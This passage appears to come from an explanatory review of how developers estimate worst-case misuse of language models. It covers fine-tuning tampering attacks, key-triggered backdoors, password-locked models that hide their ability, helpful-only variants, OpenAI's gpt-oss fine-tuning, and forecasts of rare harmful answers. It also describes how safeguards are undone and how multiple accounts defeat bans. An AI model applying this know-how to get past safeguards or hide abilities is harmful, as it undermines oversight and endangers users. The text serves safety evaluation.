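This is consistent with the containment argument, because an uncapped embedding attack could in principle try the trigger's embeddings, but it has no practical way to find them. Prompt tests fail for the same reason, and so would any other method that doesn't recover the key or the original instructions.

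How much this matters depends on which prompts the evaluator counts. If S contains only prompts that an outsider could find, the trigger isn't among them, and a low estimate is correct for everyone except the key holder. If S includes prompts that a malicious insider might know, the estimate can be wrong by any amount. Tampering could still show that a model can carry out a certain harmful instruction, but not that somebody had arranged for the model to receive one.

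Someone with the necessary access and skill has to change the weights deliberately to create such a backdoor. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce one, so a developer who controls her own training process has less reason to worry about it than someone who downloads a model from a stranger.

### Attacks with poor settings

A low tampering score may also just mean that the tester ran the attack badly. As with a prompt search, the tester reports the highest score the attack reached, and a different learning rate, dataset or number of steps might have produced a higher one. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that even their 10,000-step attack gives only a lower bound on the worst case.

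Verdicts on a model can vary widely between teams, as they did for TAR. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes TAR as the first method to prove robust under the rigorous attacks considered in the paper. TAR held up against most of the fine-tuning that Che and colleagues tried, but not when Hossain and colleagues searched a much wider range of settings.

Qi, Wei and colleagues retested such claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Casper and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that tampering results are sensitive to an attack's settings and that a safeguard can resist some kinds of tampering but fail against others. O'Brien and colleagues cite it as one reason they left TAR out of their comparison. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, judging by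 its title.

According to Casper and colleagues, papers that introduce a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial examples, while the best result confirmed by other teams is resistance to several hundred steps. The gap is smaller than it sounds because each step uses many examples. Processing 5,000 examples takes about 310 steps at a batch size of 16, a common choice, so the two figures could describe similar attacks. Comparing them requires knowing the number of examples, the number of steps and the batch size.

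Trying more settings lowers the risk of a false low score. Suppose one in ten reasonable settings would break a safeguard. A tester who picked one at random would miss the weakness 90% of the time, but one who tried 40 independent settings would miss it only about 1.5% of the time. In practice, similar settings tend to fail together, so the chance of missing it after 40 tries would be higher than that.

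The quality of the training examples also matters. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from Llama-7B, an early and weaker Meta model, the locked models surpassed Llama-7B but often stayed well below their hidden ability, no matter how many examples they received. The researchers say this weakens the conclusions of some company tests, such as one in which Anthropic looked for dangerous capabilities in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude. The problem is likely to grow as models surpass the people or systems that write the examples.

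Reinforcement learning doesn't need good examples, because the tester only has to recognise a good answer when the model produces one. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in finding mistakes, as long as the locked model sometimes got an answer right. It worked poorly on mathematics when the locked model imitated a one-billion-parameter model that almost never solved a problem, which left few correct answers to reward.

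Testers can check whether an attack works before trusting a low score from it. Xhonneux and colleagues ran their embedding attack without a cap to make sure that it could break every model, which ruled out that training had made the gradients useless to the attacker. Greenblatt and colleagues propose password-locked models for a similar purpose. A developer could lock a harmless skill in a copy of her own model, run the tampering attack on it, and see how much of the skill returns. If the attack can't recover the locked skill, its failure to find a dangerous one is weak evidence that none exists. She would learn less from a success, because a lock she made may be easier to open than one that arose in training.

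### What better tampering can and cannot fix

Whether a better attack would help depends on whether the weights contain, in usable form, what the model needs to produce the harmful answer. If they do, some change to the weights or activations can bring it out, and a low score means that the tester hasn't found that change. Trying more settings, using better examples or increasing the budget may correct this. For models trained against embedding attacks, starting the attack from rewritten requests may also help. The drawback is that stronger attacks also push the scores of all models closer together.

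Tampering can't recover information from the weights if that information arrives only with the input. If a model never learned a fact because its training data was filtered, changing its weights won't reveal the fact, although enough fine-tuning on the right text could teach it. When the fact is in a published paper, a tester can put the paper in the prompt and observe what the model does with it, but she can't supply the key to an encrypted backdoor, because only the backdoor's builder has it. Protecting against such a backdoor depends on knowing who trained the model and who could have changed its weights afterwards, which testers can't learn by attacking the finished model.

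## Using a tampered model to stand in for a jailbroken one

Users can't fine-tune a model they can reach only through a chat window, but its developer can fine-tune a copy, measure how harmful it becomes, and use the result to decide whether to release the original.

### The argument and its evidence

Let V be the model's worst-case prompt vulnerability, U the harm score of the fine-tuned copy, and τ the score at which the developer considers a model too dangerous to release. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

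1. Fine-tuning elicits at least as much harm as any prompt will (V ≤ U).
2. The fine-tuned copy stays below the danger threshold (U < τ).
3. Therefore no prompt will reach the threshold (V < τ).

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The developer can check that U < τ by running the test, and the main doubts are sampling error and whether the harm measure captures the danger she cares about. She can't check that V ≤ U on her own model without knowing the worst prompt, so she has to rely on results from other models. Fine-tuning matched or beat the known prompts on 64 of 65 unlearned models and the hidden attack on 60 of 65. In the refusal experiment, it matched or beat the prompts on eight of nine models. Fine-tuning did not generally beat the multi-turn attack Cascade, and it can miss weaknesses tied to particular inputs.

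These counts may also overstate how reliable the bound is when a developer needs it. She relies on the bound only if her fine-tuned copy scores low, but most of the evidence comes from models on which fine-tuning scored high. Tampering raised the best checkpoint of each of the eight unlearning methods above 50% accuracy on hazardous biology, except for the badly damaged TAR model. Fine-tuning can more easily beat every prompt when it recovers nearly all of the suppressed knowledge.

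Suppose ten of the 65 models had scored below the threshold after fine-tuning, and all five exceptions to the bound were among them. The bound would still hold for 92% of the models overall, but it would fail half the time for developers who relied on it. Someone could use the data from Che and colleagues to check how the exceptions are distributed.

Low scores are also rare at present, at least when testers measure willingness to answer harmful requests. Across the 21 open models that Hossain and colleagues attacked, the average StrongREJECT score was 0.81 after harmful LoRA fine-tuning and 0.82 after full fine-tuning. Adding a jailbreak text to the training examples raised the average to 0.84.

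### Casper's case for closed models

Stephen Casper, a co-author of the 65-model study, defended this use of fine-tuning in an April 2025 talk, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*. He argued that resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples "can be the basis of a safety case for closed-weight models" (Casper, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

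Casper observed that fine-tuning has been at least as good as any other method at eliciting a model's harmful capabilities, even those hidden behind an unknown trigger. This supports the bound, with the exceptions already described, such as a backdoor that only a secret key can decrypt. He also observed that the best models of the time could withstand fine-tuning on at most dozens of examples. Hardly any model could therefore pass the test, so he proposed resistance to tampering as a goal for safety research.

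The models that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues later trained on filtered data resisted much longer fine-tuning than earlier models had, but they did not resist prompts that supplied the missing knowledge. Resistance to fine-tuning is therefore evidence of what a model knows, but not of what it can do with information from a user or a search tool.

A developer making this argument also has to specify how much fine-tuning the model must withstand, because enough of it will undo any safeguard. When a company publishes the weights, the right amount depends on attackers' resources. Attackers can't fine-tune a closed model, so the test only needs enough fine-tuning to draw out more harmful behavior than prompts can. A test that is too weak for an open model could therefore be enough for a closed one. The exception is a closed model whose company sells fine-tuning as a service, because customers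 can then tamper with it too.

### Three results

Suppose the developer sets the threshold at 0.5 on a harm scale from 0 to 1.

If the fine-tuned copy scores 0.3 and the best prompt found scores 0.1, the result is reassuring as long as the bound holds. A prompt that scored 0.4 would break the bound but stay below the 0.5 threshold, so only a larger exception would matter. To know how likely a prompt above 0.5 is, the developer would need to know how often prompts beat fine-tuning and by how much, but the published counts show only how often.

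If the tampered copy scores 0.8 and the best prompt scores 0.1, the true worst case could be anywhere between the two, or above 0.8 if the copy's score isn't a valid upper bound. The developer can try to narrow the gap, or defend the release on grounds that don't depend on the model's own resistance.

If the fine-tuned copy scores 0.3 and the best prompt scores 0.6, the bound has failed and the model is over the threshold. The developer can reject this model on the prompt result alone, but she should trust the same fine-tuning recipe less on her other models, especially those trained in a similar way. She could strengthen the recipe until the copy scores above 0.6, but she would be fitting it to an attack she already knows about, so the higher score would be weak evidence that the recipe will bound the next attack.

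A developer who skipped the prompt tests would get the same 0.3 from fine-tuning whether the bound held or failed. Fine-tuning can't replace the search for prompts, because only that search can show her that the bound fails on her own model.

### Versions trained not to refuse

Some developers already test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which they have trained to answer every request. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes making one with an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewards compliance with unsafe prompts. OpenAI used the same process for ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks online for users.

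Nobody outside OpenAI can fine-tune ChatGPT agent, so a helpful-only version of it is a way to estimate the risk from prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made this assumption explicit for o3, another closed reasoning model, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They call a helpful-only o3 an "upper-bound proxy" for what an attacker could achieve by jailbreaking the model or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

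The assumption is plausible for refusal. A jailbreak works by getting past a refusal, so it can do little to a model that already refuses almost nothing. Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tend to make answers worse, so a model that complies without one should usually give better answers.

But a good prompt can also help a model use its knowledge, as it did for the original Llama model in the biology experiment. A tester who wants an upper bound should therefore also give the helpful-only version good prompts, tools and several attempts. If the developer has used unlearning, the tester would also need to try restoring the knowledge, because training a model to comply isn't meant to do that. No study described so far has compared helpful-only versions with the best jailbreaks across many models, so there is less direct evidence for the bound here than for short fine-tuning runs.

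Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the methods that eight companies reported for drawing out the abilities of models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Methods other than tampering include varying the computation available to a model and counting a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

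The most thorough published example of fine-tuning before a release addressed the risk of open weights. Anyone would be able to modify gpt-oss-120b once OpenAI published its weights, so Wallace and colleagues first tried to make the model as dangerous as they could.

They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, good training infrastructure and the ability to collect specialist data, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to comply with every request, then further versions for biology, with a web browser and expert data, and for cybersecurity, on 264 hacking challenges. This took far more effort than Che and colleagues' short fine-tuning runs.

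The danger threshold was the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either area, which contributed to the decision to release the original model.

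On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the original gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused. After fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Testing the original model with plain requests would have missed nearly all of this ability. Fine-tuning for cybersecurity helped little. The original model had never refused those tasks, and it failed mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy tool use.

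If OpenAI had offered gpt-oss only through a chat window, the same results could have served as evidence about prompts. They would have matched the reassuring case, since the fine-tuned model stayed below the threshold. Fine-tuning removed its safeguards, but the model lacked the skill to reach the threshold. This argument differs from Casper's, which relies on safeguards that resist fine-tuning, and it is harder to make as models grow more capable.

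The fine-tuned score is itself uncertain. Wallace and colleagues cite small datasets, simple tools and proxy tests for real harm as limitations. OpenAI cautions that its cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds, because better tools or elicitation could raise them substantially. Outside reviewers, including the evaluation organisations METR and SecureBio, made 22 recommendations on the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent.

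### The EU code of practice

In July 2025, the European Union published a voluntary code that providers of general-purpose AI can follow to meet their duties under its AI Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the chapter on the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to the statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Providers that don't sign the code have to show compliance in other ways (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

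Signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation, such as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. They also commit to matching both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the tools the model will have in use. Where a risk judgement depends on safeguards, they commit to testing those safeguards under pressure such as "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking". Their evaluators should have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its activations, its gradients and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only one.

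These commitments address both kinds of risk without separating them. Providers that publish their weights need fine-tuning tests because attackers can fine-tune the model, while providers of closed models need them to find out what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The commitments would give evaluators most of what they need to measure U, but they include no instruction to treat U as a ceiling on what prompts can achieve, so evaluators who treat it that way still have to justify the bound.

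### Safeguards outside the model

A fine-tuned copy shows what may be in the weights, but a commercial service also has safeguards outside the weights. Filters can block a request or an answer, staff can monitor conversations for misuse, and the company can ban accounts. U therefore describes only the model.

This matters most when the fine-tuned copy scores 0.8 and the best prompt scores 0.1. The developer could accept that some prompt may jailbreak the model and argue that filters and monitoring will still keep the harmful answer from users. She would then need evidence about those safeguards, such as how often skilled attackers get past them, which the fine-tuning score doesn't provide.

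Account bans work by limiting the number of attempts. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, and the company bans an account after 20 attempts. An attacker with one account succeeds about 18% of the time. With ten accounts and 200 attempts, the chance rises to about 87%. The ban's value therefore depends on how hard it is to open new accounts, which no test of the model can measure.

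People who download a model can switch off its filters, and its developer can't monitor them or withdraw their copies. Casper and colleagues contrast this with closed models, which a company can repair or replace. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. For published weights, the score after fine-tuning is therefore much closer to the actual risk.

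The surrounding service can also make a model more dangerous. Search tools may supply knowledge that the weights lack, and software that runs the model repeatedly may solve tasks that a single answer wouldn't. A fine-tuned copy tested without these tools could score lower than the jailbroken service. The EU code covers models, not whole AI systems, but its signatories recognise that they should consider the software around a model when assessing its risks.

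### Extrapolating from rare harmful answers

A developer can also estimate prompt risk without tampering. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a prompt the model usually refuses may still occasionally get a harmful answer. They call the chance of this the prompt's elicitation probability. A test of 1,000 prompts may find no harmful answers even though some would appear across millions of users.

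For a set of test prompts, they estimate each elicitation probability and look at how the highest ones grow with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. They assume that for large n it follows

$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

where C and k are positive constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the top prompt in 100 has a probability of 0.0001 and the top prompt in 1,000 has 0.01. In base-10 logarithms, the left side falls from 4 to 2, so it halves with each tenfold increase. The forecast is then 0.1 for the top prompt in 10,000 and about 0.32 for the top prompt in 100,000.

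Small probabilities also add up across many users. If 100,000 users each send a prompt with a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them receives one is about 63%.

The team tested the method on Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. When the team used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Most tests measured the chance of one harmful sentence, which takes less compute than sampling many answers but doesn't count other wordings.

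Unlike the fine-tuning argument, the forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies, and that the highest probabilities keep following the fitted curve. Jones and colleagues checked the curve only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. The assumption about attackers is the hardest to defend for a chatbot that people are trying to break. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break defences that had withstood earlier attacks, and an extrapolation from those earlier attacks would not be designed to predict that.

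Fine-tuning doesn't depend on a sample of prompts, so it can reveal a capability that no known prompt reaches. But Jones and colleagues point out that optimising for a behaviour may find cases too rare to occur in use, and may miss others by attacking the wrong part of the model or stopping short of the worst case. Unlike U, a forecast gives the developer an estimate tied to a number of users. Because forecasting needs only prompts and answers, she could in principle also run it on the whole service with its filters on. The researchers suggest using it to monitor live deployments.

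The two methods can check each other if the developer defines the harm score as the probability of a harmful answer. Suppose the fine-tuned copy scores 0.3 and the best prompt so far scores 0.1, but the forecast for a million prompts of the same kind is 0.4. That forecast would suggest that the bound is false for this model, before anyone had found a prompt that breaks it. A forecast of 0.2 would be consistent with the bound, but would not be evidence about attackers who change their methods.
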